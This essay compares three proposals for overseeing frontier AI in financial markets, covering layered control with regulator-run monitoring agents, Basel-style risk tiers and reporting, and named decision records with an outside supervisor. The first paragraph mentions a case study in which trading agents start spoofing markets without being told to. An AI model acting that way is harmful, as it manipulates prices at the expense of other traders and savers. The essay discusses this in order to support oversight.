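*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) is the only one of three recent proposals for overseeing AI that concerns finance. It has four layers of control. Software beside each AI model would block forbidden behaviour within milliseconds, and each firm would supervise its own models. Regulators would run AI agents that read anonymised data from many firms, looking for collusion or signs of instability. Independent auditors would check the rest. The paper's case study concerns trading agents that start spoofing without being told to.

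If 50 funds each sold a moderate amount on the same model's advice, each broker might see nothing unusual, but the regulator's agents, reading all the brokers' data, could detect the combined selling within minutes. They could then warn the exchanges or trigger a limit on combined orders. The regulator would need to run its agents on a different model from the traders', because the same fake headline might otherwise mislead both.

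This system would do much less about unequal access. Anonymised data could show that one group of accounts was winning steadily, but not that the group had bought an exclusive licence. By the time the pattern was clear, the savers on the other side of those trades would have lost money.

The second proposal, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), adapts bank regulation to govern AI rather than finance. It starts from Basel III, the international banking rules written after the 2008 crisis. One layer of the system would send reports of dangerous abilities or security failures to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to groups of experts. The other would require stronger precautions as a model became riskier, much as banks need more capital for riskier assets.

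The proposed reporting system covers models that developers use internally, so it might apply when a developer keeps its best model and trades with it, a case that other rules miss. But the abilities developers would be asked to report include hacking, biology, chemistry and persuasion, but not trading. Someone would have to add that category and a group of experts on markets. The system would also start as a voluntary pilot, because neither of the American agencies Mehta suggests has the power to compel developers to report.

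His measure of risk would need changing too:

risk score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from zero to one, and reach depends on how many users and other systems the model can affect. A model with a compute score of 100, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 1, meaning it is as widely used as any model, scores 50 (100 × 0.5 × 1). If the developer sells it to one hedge fund and its reach falls to 0.01, it scores 0.5. But that fund might trade more than all the small users combined, so for a trading model, reach should mean the share of the market's trading that follows its advice.

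*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) is also about frontier AI in general, but its proposal is the easiest to apply to access. A named person would own each important decision, and a record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. An outside supervisor would read the full record and could stop a release, while the public would get a summary. A developer could publish such summaries on its own, but it would take a contract to give an outsider the power to stop a release and a law to make that power last.

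For the example model, the summary could name the person who chose the first customers, the rule they used and the date when everyone else would get access. It could also include how many firms had applied and how many the developer had refused. This would not force the developer to give the smaller fund access, but the fund would know whom to complain to while the first customers still had a lead. The banks without Mythos mostly did not know this in time.

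Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it. They do not treat any particular ratio as safe. For a trading model, the comparison would show whether a three-month test could finish before the next release. If releases were 12 weeks apart, as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were, the test would finish about a week after the next release.

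They admit that an open-weight model leaves no company for the supervisor to work inside, and that a developer could withdraw from a contract when it was most needed. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. Still, even a short public record would make secret trading less profitable, because market makers who knew how good the model was would move prices further after each order.
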